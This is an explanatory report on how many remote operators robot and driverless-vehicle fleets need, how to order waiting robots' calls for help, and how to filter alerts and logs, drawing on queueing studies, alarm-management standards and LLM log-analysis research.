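The most optimistic estimates are for driverless cars. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) reports an Erlang C estimate that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States, assuming that each car needs help once every 397 hours and that help takes five minutes. About 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment, or roughly 630 for every operator employed, on or off shift.

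Waymo employs about 280 assistants by the earlier estimate, or one for only about every 11 cars. The call rate probably explains much of the gap. The 397 hours are based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged (stopped driving themselves) in California in 2018, so they leave out quick requests for confirmation. A robot company that estimated its calls from breakdowns alone could undercount them in the same way. Waymo may also keep spare staff for busy periods.

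Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled a more demanding kind of help. When a car approached something it was unsure of, software would simulate many possible futures and send each to a different operator, so that an answer was ready whichever one happened. One car's call would create hundreds of tasks at once.

One analysis of a taxi fleet assumed 70,000 miles per car per year, one disengagement every 5,205 miles and one minute per task. It set staffing so that there was only a 0.1 percent chance of all the operators being busy. When tasks came in batches of 500, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more operators than it had taxis. That is still a lot of staff for a fleet that would average only one or two calls an hour, and nearly all of them would be there to handle the large batches.

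In the results for whole cities, the number of operators needed grows more slowly than the miles driven. People in Los Angeles drive slightly more than twice as many miles as people in Minneapolis, but Los Angeles would need only 84 percent more operators. Doubling the batch size, however, doubles the number of operators needed.

Steering vehicles remotely for whole trips saves far less labour than helping them only when they call. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated Dutch lorries that were steered remotely for every trip. Drivers became free only while lorries were loading or unloading, and waiting lorries joined a first-come, first-served queue. The fleet needed up to 0.6 drivers per lorry to avoid any delay, or as few as 0.4 (one driver for every 2.5 lorries) if the company accepted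 a small delay. A pavement robot that needs steering for most of its route would have the same problem.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) trained a robot arm on four tasks and recorded how long it ran alone and how long a person spent intervening. The arm needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds while learning to insert a disk, and 42 seconds in 1,365 while learning a test-tube task. From these times, the paper estimates that one person looking after ten such arms would be busy 8.5 percent of the time with the disk task and 30.8 percent with the test-tube task. The paper cautions that these averages do not set an upper limit on how many arms might need help at once or how long they would wait.

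Adding robots can also leave staff with less free time. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) describes a simulated hospital with two porters at night, eight by day and seven in the evening, a roster chosen to keep their utilisation below 85 percent. Two robots took up 56 minutes of porters' time a day per 100 beds. The porters' useful breaks, those of at least ten minutes, shrank by 11.5 minutes, and the share of urgent requests that were late or unfinished rose by 0.82 percentage points.

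More staff would not always have helped, because robots and porters also queued for lifts. In one scenario without robots, doubling lift capacity cut late requests from 55 percent to 3 percent. A company with long delays should check whether its robots are waiting for a person before hiring more staff.

### When calls come together

Most of these models treat calls as independent. In Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues shared human helpers among 100 simulated robots, but each robot ran in its own copy of the environment, so none could block another's path. In a street or a hospital, robots share doorways, weather and helpers, and their calls often come at the same time.

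Waits grow when calls arrive in groups, even small ones. Suppose the 20 calls an hour to one operator arrive in ten pairs, perhaps because robots travel in twos and get stuck behind the same bin lorry. The operator's utilisation stays at two-thirds, but the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 7. If the calls arrive in fours, it rises to 13 minutes. Pooling operators reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. When five operators share 100 robots, calls in groups of five raise the average wait from 24 seconds to 2 minutes 12 seconds.

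Daw and colleagues found the same problem in their staffing calculations. A planner who treats batches of calls as a higher average rate of single calls will always hire too few operators.

Difficult places are one cause of bunching, and a company can often predict them. Nickerson and Skiena considered three vehicles following the same route through three traffic circles, each of which needed an operator's full attention. If the vehicles set off at the wrong intervals, two would enter different circles at the same time. Some intervals avoid every overlap, but traffic can still cause one. Finding the best intervals for vehicles on different routes is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of vehicles grows.

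Slow robots have an easier solution, which is to stop before a difficult place if the operator is busy and enter when the operator is free. Nickerson and Skiena suggest this for vehicles that can pull over. A delivery robot can wait at a kerb much more safely than a taxi can in a traffic lane.

The timing of calls can also depend on how busy the helpers are. In the hospital Siwek and Świetlicka studied, robots often set off when no porter was free. If porters did all the loading and receiving, a robot waited an average of 8.1 minutes for one, compared with 5.8 minutes when the same number of trips began at random times. A queueing formula based on random calls would give the same wait in both cases, because the number of trips was the same.

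None of the formulas account for a single event that stops much of a fleet. Goodall's figure of 19,072 operators would be far too low if the 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston all needed a remote driver at once.

A company with call records can test its staffing for ordinary days without assuming that calls arrive independently. It can replay the actual times and lengths of its calls in a simulation, add or remove an operator, and see how long the robots would have waited. To plan for a larger fleet, it should add simulated robots to the same routes and busy hours, because spreading the extra calls evenly over the day would understate how much calls bunch together. The simulation also needs to include the time operators take to understand each scene, which may be missing from the records if timing starts at the first command.

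## Which waiting robot should be helped first?

The length of a queue depends on staffing and call rates, but the disruption caused by waiting also depends on the order in which operators take the calls. First come, first served is the simplest order. It needs no estimates, and every robot gets its turn. But suppose a robot stuck in an empty storeroom, where it is in nobody's way, calls ten seconds before one that is blocking a lift. If the storeroom robot needs five minutes of help, everyone who wants the lift has to wait five minutes.

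*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) tested software that gave people jobs in the order the jobs arose. Thirty students used it while packing orders and dealing with stuck robots in a simulated warehouse with ten robots. On average, they filled fewer than 8 of 26 orders. People averaged more than 20 in all the later tests, which did not use that software. The gap probably overstates the harm, because the first group was paid for following suggestions as well as for filling orders, and many of the later participants had practised a week earlier.

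Operators who decide for themselves which robot to help first can also choose badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Chien and colleagues in which robots reported their own faults in an event log. People with six robots did no better than people with three, and some did significantly worse. They gave attention to minor problems, which left less for urgent ones.

### Smith's rule

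Smith's rule, a result from scheduling theory published in 1956, gives a better order. Each waiting robot's score is the loss from a minute's delay divided by the expected minutes of help, and the operator helps the robot with the highest score first. Suppose robot A loses 10 units per minute of delay and needs 5 minutes of help, while robot B loses 1 unit per minute and needs 15 seconds. A scores 10/5 = 2 and B scores 1/0.25 = 4, so B goes first, even though each minute of delay causes ten times the loss for A.

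| Order | Cost of A's delay | Cost of B's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 × 5 = 50 | 1 × 5.25 = 5.25 | 55.25 |
| B first | 10 × 5.25 = 52.50 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 52.75 |

Helping B first keeps A waiting 15 seconds longer, which costs 2.50, while helping A first keeps B waiting five minutes longer, which costs 5. The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a longer queue, and repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order produces the ranking by score.

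B should go first only if its call takes less than 30 seconds. The estimate of call length must therefore include the time the operator spends understanding the scene. If that adds 20 seconds to each call, B's score drops to 1.7 and A's only to 1.9, so A should go first.

The rule also works when new calls keep arriving at random. Suppose an operator gets 15 one-minute calls and 5 five-minute calls an hour, all with the same cost of delay. First come, first served gives an average wait of 3.5 minutes. Taking the one-minute calls first cuts that by a third, to 2.3 minutes, but raises the average wait for the five-minute calls from 3.5 minutes to 4.7. On a very busy shift they could wait far longer, so a company might move any routine call to the front once it has waited, say, 20 minutes.

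### When somebody could get hurt

Smith's rule can leave a robot waiting in a dangerous place because helping it would take a long time. Suppose a robot stopped on a road crossing costs 10 a minute in lost deliveries and needs four minutes of steering, which gives it a score of 2.5. Eight quick confirmations with B's score of 4 would go first and keep it on the road for another two minutes. An engineer could enter a cost of 1,000 a minute for crossings, but the order would then depend on how accurate that guess was. Smith's rule also assumes, like the threshold formula, that every minute of waiting costs the same, which is wrong for a robot standing in traffic.

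A company should therefore rank dangerous calls separately. Any robot standing in a road or a fire exit could go ahead of all routine calls, and Smith's rule would order only the rest. If a dangerous call arrives while an operator is handling a routine one, the operator should switch to it as long as the first robot can safely wait. The dangerous call can often be short, because the operator only has to move the robot to the kerb, and any remaining work can go back into the routine queue. This works only if few calls qualify. If engineers mark half of all calls as dangerous, the operator will again have to choose among them without help.

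### Copying an operator's choices

A company may not know what each robot's delay costs, but an operator with only a few robots can often see which one needs help most. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) used operators' choices of which robot to help to train a ranking. Each operator first managed four robots while software recorded which one they took over at each moment. The software then chose which robot the same operator should take over in a fleet of twelve.

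The comparative method gives each robot a score based on its state, such as its position, and assumes that people tend to pick robots with higher scores. A robot with one more point than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. When an operator picks one robot out of four, the choice shows only that it needed help more than the other three, which may also have been in trouble. A simpler method treated every unchosen robot as one that needed no help. In simulated fleets of twelve, with a program standing in for the operator, the comparative method picked the right robot 79 percent of the time and the simpler one 32 percent.

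Twelve people then guided twelve simulated robots past hazards in a video game. The robots did significantly better when the software regularly switched the person to a new robot than when people chose for themselves. People also agreed more strongly that the work was easy (4.5 compared with 2.9 on a seven-point scale). The learned rankings differed between people. One ranking favoured robots near the goal and another favoured robots near health packs, because that was where the robots each person had trained tended to fail.

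The test on real hardware used only three small robots, and one of the researchers was the operator, so it provides little evidence about real fleets. The method also copies an operator's bad habits. Hoque and colleagues later objected that even a small fleet can be hard for one person to watch and control, in which case the choices used for training may be poor too.

### An index for each robot

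In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) calculate the ranking instead of learning it from people. In their main example, delivery robots follow routes of waypoints. At each waypoint a robot may move on, stay where it is or get stuck, and the chance of each outcome changes if an operator takes over. A stuck robot stays stuck until somebody helps. Operators can also help robots that are still moving, for instance to get them through a difficult junction.

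Planning for all the robots at once quickly becomes impossible as the fleet grows. A robot with seven waypoints has about 15 possible states, so 25 such robots have more than 10²⁹ combinations. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat each robot as a restless bandit. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler must choose which machine to play, and a restless machine changes state even when nobody is playing it.

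The calculation adds an imaginary charge for each minute of an operator's time. A robot is worth helping if the charge is below a certain threshold, called the robot's Whittle index. Available operators go to the robots with the highest indices. In the simplest case, where all the waiting robots are stuck and cause no further losses once freed, this gives the same order as Smith's rule. But the index can also compare a stuck robot with one that is about to get stuck.

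In 100 simulated problems with up to four robots and two operators, the index performed at most about 13% worse than the best possible plan. The gap grew as each operator had more robots to cover. For larger fleets, of up to 25 robots, nobody could calculate the best plan, but the index beat the simpler methods, the worst of which sent operators to stuck robots at random. A method that looked two steps ahead took 62 seconds to assign three operators among nine robots, while the index took less than two millionths of a second.

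The inputs are harder to get, because a company would need to know the chance of success at every waypoint with and without an operator, and a fleet that seldom fails produces little data on this. The index also assumes that operators are identical and lose nothing by switching between robots. In practice, an operator who has spent 40 seconds working out one scene should usually finish that call, even if another robot's index has risen slightly above the current robot's.

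Later researchers changed some of these assumptions. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Cai and colleagues for scheduling help when the length of each task is known, and a 2024 bidding system by Costen and colleagues that also learns how good the operator is. Dahiya's *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets* added limits on how long a robot may wait in each place. When several requests arrived together, a greedy method, which picks the best-looking request next without searching every possible order, came close to the optimum. In Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital simulation, an exact scheduling program likewise chose robot trips no better than a quick forecast did, so a company probably loses little by starting with a simple rule.

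### Robots that learn from the help

Hoque and colleagues designed Fleet-DAgger for robots that learn from their operators. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), an article based on that work, explains that the robots share their software and what they learn from their mistakes, so helping one can improve the whole fleet.

At each step, every robot gets a priority score, and a free helper goes to the highest-scoring robot without a helper. Helpers stay for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching back and forth between robots. The researchers' preferred version put robots that had failed and needed a reset first, then those whose software was most uncertain, then those most at risk of failing. For an initial period, however, failed robots got no help, because the fleet learns nothing from a reset and a badly trained robot will soon fail again. Steering another robot through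 a hard spot, by contrast, gives the whole fleet an example to learn from.

The researchers measured return on human effort, which is roughly the number of tasks the fleet completes per unit of human time. They simulated 100 robots and 10 helpers on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robot hand. Their version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the four methods they compared it with, though the margin was smaller on the cube task. The robots also needed more resets on that task, perhaps because each reset gave a robot that could not yet do the task another chance to drop the cube.

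The helpers in those simulations were programs. When two people helped four real arms push cubes, the same version still came first, but only narrowly. People sometimes choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so an arm that has learned from them can be uncertain without needing help. The model also assumes that people understand each scene perfectly and switch robots without delay.

During an initial training period, a delivery company could leave failed robots in a fenced test yard but not on the pavement. *HELP* (2026) describes a more practical arrangement for training robots, in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots, resets them by hand and uses a portable keyboard to flag any that need a takeover. A predictive model can also flag a robot. The second person then sees that robot's camera view in virtual reality and takes control. Because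 different people do the resets and the takeovers, the two kinds of call no longer compete for the same person's time.

### Why separate scores can fail

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proved that any formula that scores each caller only on its own situation will, in some cases, put the wrong question first. Their callers are software agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or ask the person to supply.

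The researchers give an example with three agents. Delaying A adds a penalty of 4 per period, but A has a 75 percent chance of finding its own answer. Delaying B adds 1 per period, and B has a 10 percent chance of finding its own answer. Delaying C adds 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer its question. The table shows the expected total penalty depending on which question the person answers first.

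| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. B will probably still need an answer in the next period, but the delay does little harm. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A will usually find its own answer while the person helps B, which leaves the person free to help C next. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting.

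Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the extra cost of having each pair of agents share a person instead of having one each. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their pairwise policy cost an average of 0.07 percent more than the best possible plan. It cost 18 percent less than always asking the costliest question first, 29 percent less than searching once before asking, and 31 percent less than asking in random order.

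Most of that saving comes from better decisions about when to search and when to ask, and little from the pairwise prices. A policy that planned well for each agent but ignored the others cost only about 1 percent more than the pairwise policy. The prices matter more when many agents share one person, and with 48 tasks they saved 12 percent.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for robots. The model assumes that every answer takes one period, but a robot's call may take 15 seconds or ten minutes. Agents in the model can do other work while they wait, but a stuck robot usually can't. An agent loses only a little time when a search fails, whereas a robot that tries again may wedge itself in tighter. The agents' tasks are all there at the start, while new robots keep calling. The model also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but real operators can make mistakes.

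Some of these differences make the robots' problem easier. If no agent can find its own answer or has other work to do, the best order again runs from the most harmful delay to the least, which is Smith's rule for calls of equal length. A robot with a wheel in a drain will not free itself, so scoring each robot separately may be enough for a queue of such robots. But a robot waiting behind a crowd is more like A, because the crowd may move. An operator might do better to first help a robot stuck behind a parked scooter, even if its delay is less harmful, particularly if others are waiting.

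Unlike the agents, robots can also block each other. If a robot stuck in a narrow corridor has a delay penalty of 1 per minute and blocks four others with the same penalty, the total penalty for its delay is 5 per minute. The software can include this in the score only if it has data on which robots are blocking which others.

### Who should take the call

The choice of helper matters too. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied a nursing robot that fetched medicines from shelves and could call either a remote operator or someone in the same room. Their software gave each person a score for each call and chose the higher one:

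score = m × (u(1 + s)/(1 + u) − c).

Here m measures how well the person's abilities match the problem, u is the urgency from 0 to 1, s is higher for people who have solved past problems quickly, and c is the person's share of all the time spent on calls so far. The software updates its estimates of people's abilities after each call.

Ten pairs of people solved Sudoku puzzles between calls. When the software assigned the calls, the robot spent a total of 258 seconds waiting for or receiving help, compared with 313 seconds under random assignment. The share of the robot's problems solved in time rose from 69 to 85 percent. The gap between the two people's time on calls shrank from 132 to 34 seconds, and they solved just as many puzzles as with random assignment.

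Random assignment is easy to beat, though. The person in the room solved at least 99 percent of their problems in time under either method, and only that person could move objects too big for the robot's gripper. A fixed rule that always sent those problems to that person might have achieved much of the gain. The published formula can also give the less suitable person the higher score. If the two people have shared the work equally and usually take half the time allowed, this happens for any call with an urgency below 0.5, because the bracket is then negative.

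*Methods and Systems for Dispatching Assistance to Robots* (Anderson, Yip and colleagues, 2022), a patent belonging to the Canadian company A&K Robotics, describes a similar system for cleaning robots in places such as airports and hospitals. The software compares the robot's problem with each worker's location, skills and tools, and notifies the worker with the most matches. If that worker declines, the software sends the request to the next one. A worker can also offer to come later, and the software then keeps looking for someone who can come sooner. A patent doesn't show that the system works, but when workers have other duties, there must be some way to pass on the calls they refuse.

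The nearest qualified person may also be the wrong one to interrupt. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a field study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented it, depending on staff workload and how much the robot interrupted them. If the software considers only skill and distance, it will keep calling the most skilled person nearby, even when that person is busy.

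### Filters and suggestions

Some software also selects which requests the operator sees. In their warehouse, Rosenfeld and colleagues' "smart filter" compared up to 520 possible actions, such as unloading an item or clearing an obstacle, and suggested only the one that should lead to the most completed orders. In a second session, fifteen students who used the filter did significantly better than fifteen who worked without it.

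The filter's estimate of future output falls by an amount proportional to the square of the number of idle robots. Getting one of three idle robots moving therefore raises the estimate five times as much as getting the only idle robot moving. As in Wang and colleagues' example, the value of helping a robot depends on the state of the others.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built a successor for people searching a simulated town with six drones. It offers three suggestions at a time, and people found significantly more targets with it than without. When a drone detects a person with fairly high confidence, it stops and calls the operator. When its confidence is lower, it sends an alert with a time limit and keeps scanning, then either withdraws the alert or makes it more urgent. A pavement robot waiting for a crowd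 to move could also send an alert with a time limit, then withdraw it if the crowd moves or make it more urgent if the crowd stays.

Filters can merge several alerts about the same blocked corridor, but hiding a real request is more dangerous because the robot gets no help, just as with a missed call. A filter should delay low-priority requests rather than delete them, and show them again if the robot is still stuck after a few minutes.

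Operators do not always follow suggestions. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments, planning further ahead could produce better advice, but technically minded operators followed advice from simpler planning significantly more often, which may be because they could see the reasons for it more easily. How suggestions are displayed also matters. Barr and colleagues first put drone alerts and suggestions in separate tabs, and operators who felt pressed to answer the alerts often missed the suggestions. The researchers then put both in one list, in different colours. In Swamy and colleagues' pilot study, people who could see every robot, with the suggested one highlighted, tended to get confused. They preferred to have the software switch them to a robot automatically.

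Automatic switching makes a wrong choice harder to notice. In Swamy and colleagues' simulation, the software picked the wrong robot about one time in five. Each choice there lasted only fifteen time steps, but in a service fleet it could last a whole call while a more urgent robot waited out of sight. An operator who only gets a suggestion can overrule it, but would have to check the other robots to know it was wrong, and the ranking was supposed to save that work. In the first warehouse test, people who earned money by following poor suggestions filled very few orders.

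Software can also fail by leaving out a good suggestion. In simulations for five of the operators whose sessions Barr and colleagues used in training, stricter settings for detection alerts would have found more targets. But the software suggested stricter settings in only 11 percent of the simulated situations, and otherwise suggested dealing with another alert. An operator who relied only on the suggestions would seldom have thought of changing the settings.

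For routine calls, a company could let the software open the next call automatically, as long as the operator can still see where the other waiting robots are and how long they have waited, and can switch to one of them. Robots in dangerous places should stay at the top of the queue regardless of the learned ranking.

### After the easy calls disappear

As robots learn from their operators, they should need less help, but Robohub also warns of a "long tail" of situations missing from their training data. Suppose the operator gets 15 one-minute calls and 5 five-minute calls an hour, and the robots learn to handle 12 of the one-minute problems alone. The number of calls falls by 60 percent, but the work falls by only 30 percent, and the average call grows from 2 minutes to 3.5. Taking short calls first then cuts the average wait by only 13 percent, down from a third, because few short calls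 remain.

If the company then adds robots until the operator is as busy as before, the average wait under first come, first served rises from 3.5 minutes to 4.6, because the operator is more likely to be in the middle of a long call when a new one arrives. The remaining problems are also harder, so the company would probably gain more by sending each call to someone who knows that kind of problem than by refining the queue order.

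## How are alerts and log messages reduced to those that need action?

Ranking the queue helps only if the queue contains problems that somebody can act on, and a fleet produces far more messages than actionable problems. A log entry is a record that a machine writes for later use, such as "lift requested". An alert is a message that software shows to a person because something may be wrong. A call for help is more urgent than either, because the robot usually stands still until somebody answers.

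Oil refineries and power stations had too many alarms long before robot fleets existed. On an old control panel, every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring. Computers let engineers add an alarm by typing in a limit, and many plants ended up with alarms on almost everything. Industry bodies responded with three closely related documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British body, published a guide called EEMUA 191 in 1999. The current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted that standard as IEC 62682, whose second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

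ISA-18.2, as quoted in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The consultancy page exida's *Alarm Management* explains that this excludes notices meant for a maintenance technician and records of normal events, such as a valve closing. In a robot fleet, calls for help and alerts that an operator must act on soon fit the definition. A message that a battery has lost a tenth of its capacity since spring belongs in a maintenance report instead.

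### One blocked lift

Suppose a bed blocks the doors of a hospital lift for ten minutes. Four delivery robots come to use the lift, the first just as the blockage begins and the others at two-minute intervals. Each robot repeats its lift request every ten seconds and logs every 30 seconds that it isn't making progress. The lift tries to close its doors every 15 seconds. People in the lobby step in front of robots six times, for a few seconds each, and a fifth robot parked nearby keeps losing and regaining track of its position.

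| Messages in ten minutes | Number |
|---|---|
| Lift request unanswered | 168 |
| No progress | 56 |
| Lift doors blocked / doors reopened | 80 |
| Path blocked / path clear | 12 |
| Position uncertain / position restored | 24 |
| Delivery late | 4 |
| Total | 344 |

An operator who saw all of these would get one every 1.7 seconds. Six steps can cut them to two alerts.

| Step | Messages left |
|---|---|
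| Leave normal events in the log | 286 |
| Merge repeats | 31 |
| Wait 15 seconds before alerting | 25 |
| Use separate on and off levels | 14 |
| Group by place and kind | 5 |
| Suppress consequences of the blocked doors | 2 |

Most of the reduction comes from merging repeated alerts. While the same problem lasts on the same machine, the software shows one line with the time it began and a count of the repeats. The count matters because a robot that has failed to get a lift 60 times needs more attention than one that has failed twice.

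The 15-second wait removes the alerts caused by the six people who stepped in front of a robot and moved on. These are fleeting alarms, a term that IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) takes from the standards for alarms that come and go quickly without repeating. The wait also delays every genuine alert of the same kind by 15 seconds, so engineers should set it to zero for collisions or for a robot standing in a road.

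The fifth robot's alert is a chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly. The robot's software raises an alert when confidence in its position drops below 60 percent, and the figure keeps moving between 55 and 65. If the alert clears only above 75 percent, the robot sends one alert instead of twelve. Plant engineers call the gap between the two levels a deadband. If the gap is too wide, the alert stays on the screen long after the robot has recovered.

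Grouping combines four robots' unanswered lift requests into one line, and their other messages in the same way. The robots may also have sent four calls for help, and one porter can answer all four by moving the bed. The software can merge these calls too, but it should keep a list of the robots that called and check afterwards that each has moved off.

The last step is to suppress alerts caused by a problem that already has its own alert. While a lift's doors are blocked, any robot whose route uses that lift will wait, make no progress and run late, so the operator needs only the alert about the doors. The suppression has to end when the doors close. If a robot is still standing in the lobby a minute later, it has some other problem and its alert should appear. Plant operators can also hide a nuisance alarm by hand, which the standards call shelving, with a time limit so that the alarm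 returns even if they forget it.

The software then has to give each of the two remaining alerts a priority. EEMUA bases priority on how severe the consequence would be and how soon it would happen. A blocked lift might normally be medium priority, but if one of the four robots is carrying an urgent blood sample, the combined alert should be high priority. So the software must set the priority using all the messages in a group, including the hidden ones. The parked robot's position alert can be low priority.

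If the operator doesn't respond within, say, two minutes, the alert passes to a colleague and then to a supervisor. It should also go to the porters' desk, because nobody can move a bed remotely. The timer should run until the lift works again. If it stops when someone clicks "acknowledge", the alert can be silenced while the bed is still blocking the lift.

### Alarm targets in process plants

The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the following targets and credits most of them to IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2, some jointly with EEMUA 191.

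| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds acts as a deadband. For a fleet that works 14 hours a day, 1 percent of that time would be about eight minutes.

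Plants often missed these targets by a wide margin. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. About 35 percent of actual alarms were high priority, compared with the recommended 5 percent. At those rates, a petrochemical operator would get 525 high-priority alarms a day, compared with about seven under the guideline. In a university dissertation on two companies' alarm data, Hills also found that high-priority alarms were about five to six times as common as the standards allow. This may happen because an engineer setting one alarm's priority has little reason to consider all the others.

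A few badly set alarms often cause much of the operators' alarm load. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85 percent of all alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 percent. The average rate had been one alarm a minute, but it fell by only 26 percent and was still about seven times the target.

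*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, found that about a third met the target in normal operation. About another quarter had one or two alarms per ten minutes, which EEMUA considered manageable.

### What does not carry over to robots

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that the figures suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other industries need to set their own. It says the target of one alarm every ten minutes reflects the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Helping a robot is usually quicker. The operator in the earlier queueing example took 20 two-minute calls an hour, a rate that would count as poor in a refinery, but was idle for a third of the time.

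A fleet should set its alert limits in minutes of operator work. In ten minutes, an operator can handle 40 confirmations of 15 seconds each, but only two five-minute calls. The threshold for an alert flood needs the same adjustment. In an industrial plant, a flood starts at the eleventh alarm in ten minutes, but an operator taking two-minute calls falls behind from the sixth.

Suppressing alarms that follow from another fault is harder in a fleet because robots move. A pump always feeds the same pipe, so an engineer can list once which alarms its failure will cause. A blocked lift causes messages only from robots whose current routes go through it, so the software needs every robot's position and plan. EEMUA's guidance now covers remote control rooms and plant spread over several places, which resemble a fleet more closely than a refinery does, but most of that equipment doesn't move.

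Fleets also contain many robots of the same model. If six robots in six buildings report the same sensor error in one morning, the cause may be six dirty lenses or one faulty software update. Grouping alerts only by location would split those caused by the update into six groups, so the software should also group alerts by robot model and software version.

### Language models and robot logs

InOrbit's software can filter incidents from mixed fleets and respond to some of them automatically, but the company's page gives no measured results. Research on robots has mostly explained failures after they happen. According to the review *LLM4Log* (2026), the usual way to find anomalies in logs is to cut the log into time windows, convert each into a form a model can process, and score how abnormal it looks. This normally detects trouble that has already begun rather than predicting a failure.

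Language models can also sort failures by type. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used one model to explain each failure and another to group the explanations into recurring types. The failures came from records of robots in kitchens and offices and from dashcam videos of car crashes. Fleet operators could use such groups to notice, for example, that 30 apparently separate alerts share a cause.

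The closest test on working vehicles comes from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, started from brief incident reports, whose stated times could be several minutes too late, and recordings of several gigabytes. Conventional software searched the logs for errors and picked out abnormal signals. A language model then condensed these into a timeline from the last normal moment to the failure. Several copies of the model proposed causes separately, and only one saw the reporter's theory, so a wrong guess could not mislead the others.

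On 12 past incidents, the system included the faulty file among its top three suggestions 10 times, compared with 8 times for a single model working alone. It was less clear whether the explanations were right, since one expert accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in only four. Both agreed that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases, including two where neither accepted any explanation. An operator or engineer could therefore get some use from the timeline even when the explanation is wrong, so software should display the two separately.

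Each incident cost a median of $8.69 to analyse, which is cheap for an investigation. But the same analysis of 1,000 alerts a day would cost nearly $9,000 a day, so a fleet would need a simpler way to filter alerts as they arrive.

### How much filters remove, and what they lose

Better measurements exist for computer systems. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe a large internet company where one system could produce more than 288,000 alerts a day. They chose a small model for live filtering because a language model would have been too slow and expensive. The software adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, then looks for real alerts that keep appearing alongside it. Those alerts are probably noise, because they fire whether or not anything is broken.

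This filter removed between 93.8 and 95.5 percent of alerts in four services. A system with 288,000 alerts a day would still have about 15,000 left. The percentage doesn't show how many of the removed alerts reported real faults, and in a robot fleet a real fault that nobody has repaired for a month could look just like noise. A separate part of the system used language models to propose changes to 1,174 alert rules. The company's engineers accepted 375 of these proposals, so applying them all without review would have made about 800 changes that the engineers had not approved.

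Preventing faults can work better than hiding alerts. In the six months after an online service introduced *Bian Que* (2026), a system of AI agents for running such services, alerts fell by 75 percent and the share needing no action fell from 80 to 15 percent. For every 100 alerts before, there were 25 afterwards, but the number needing action barely changed, from 20 to about 21, so nearly all the alerts that disappeared had needed no action. Alerts fell mainly because the system blocked faulty software releases and caught slow deterioration before it set off alerts. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. A robot company could try each update on a few robots first and hold it back if their alerts increase.

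Neither result shows how many real problems were missed. Computer-security researchers can measure this because they know which activity in their test data was an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's network. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and gave language models 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used smaller test sets.

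| Filter (computer security, not robots) | Filtered out | Real problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| Canale, model alone | 90% of false alarms | 31–44% of attacks shown to it |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common methods | 86–91.5% of all alerts | 40–70% of attack alerts |
| Tsegai and colleagues, stricter method | 82% of all alerts | 3% of attack alerts |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | all 30 false alarms | 1 of 5 attack alerts |

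On another set of 100 alerts, GPT-5 judged 98 correctly, but half of the 100 were real, a far higher share than a working centre or a robot fleet would receive.

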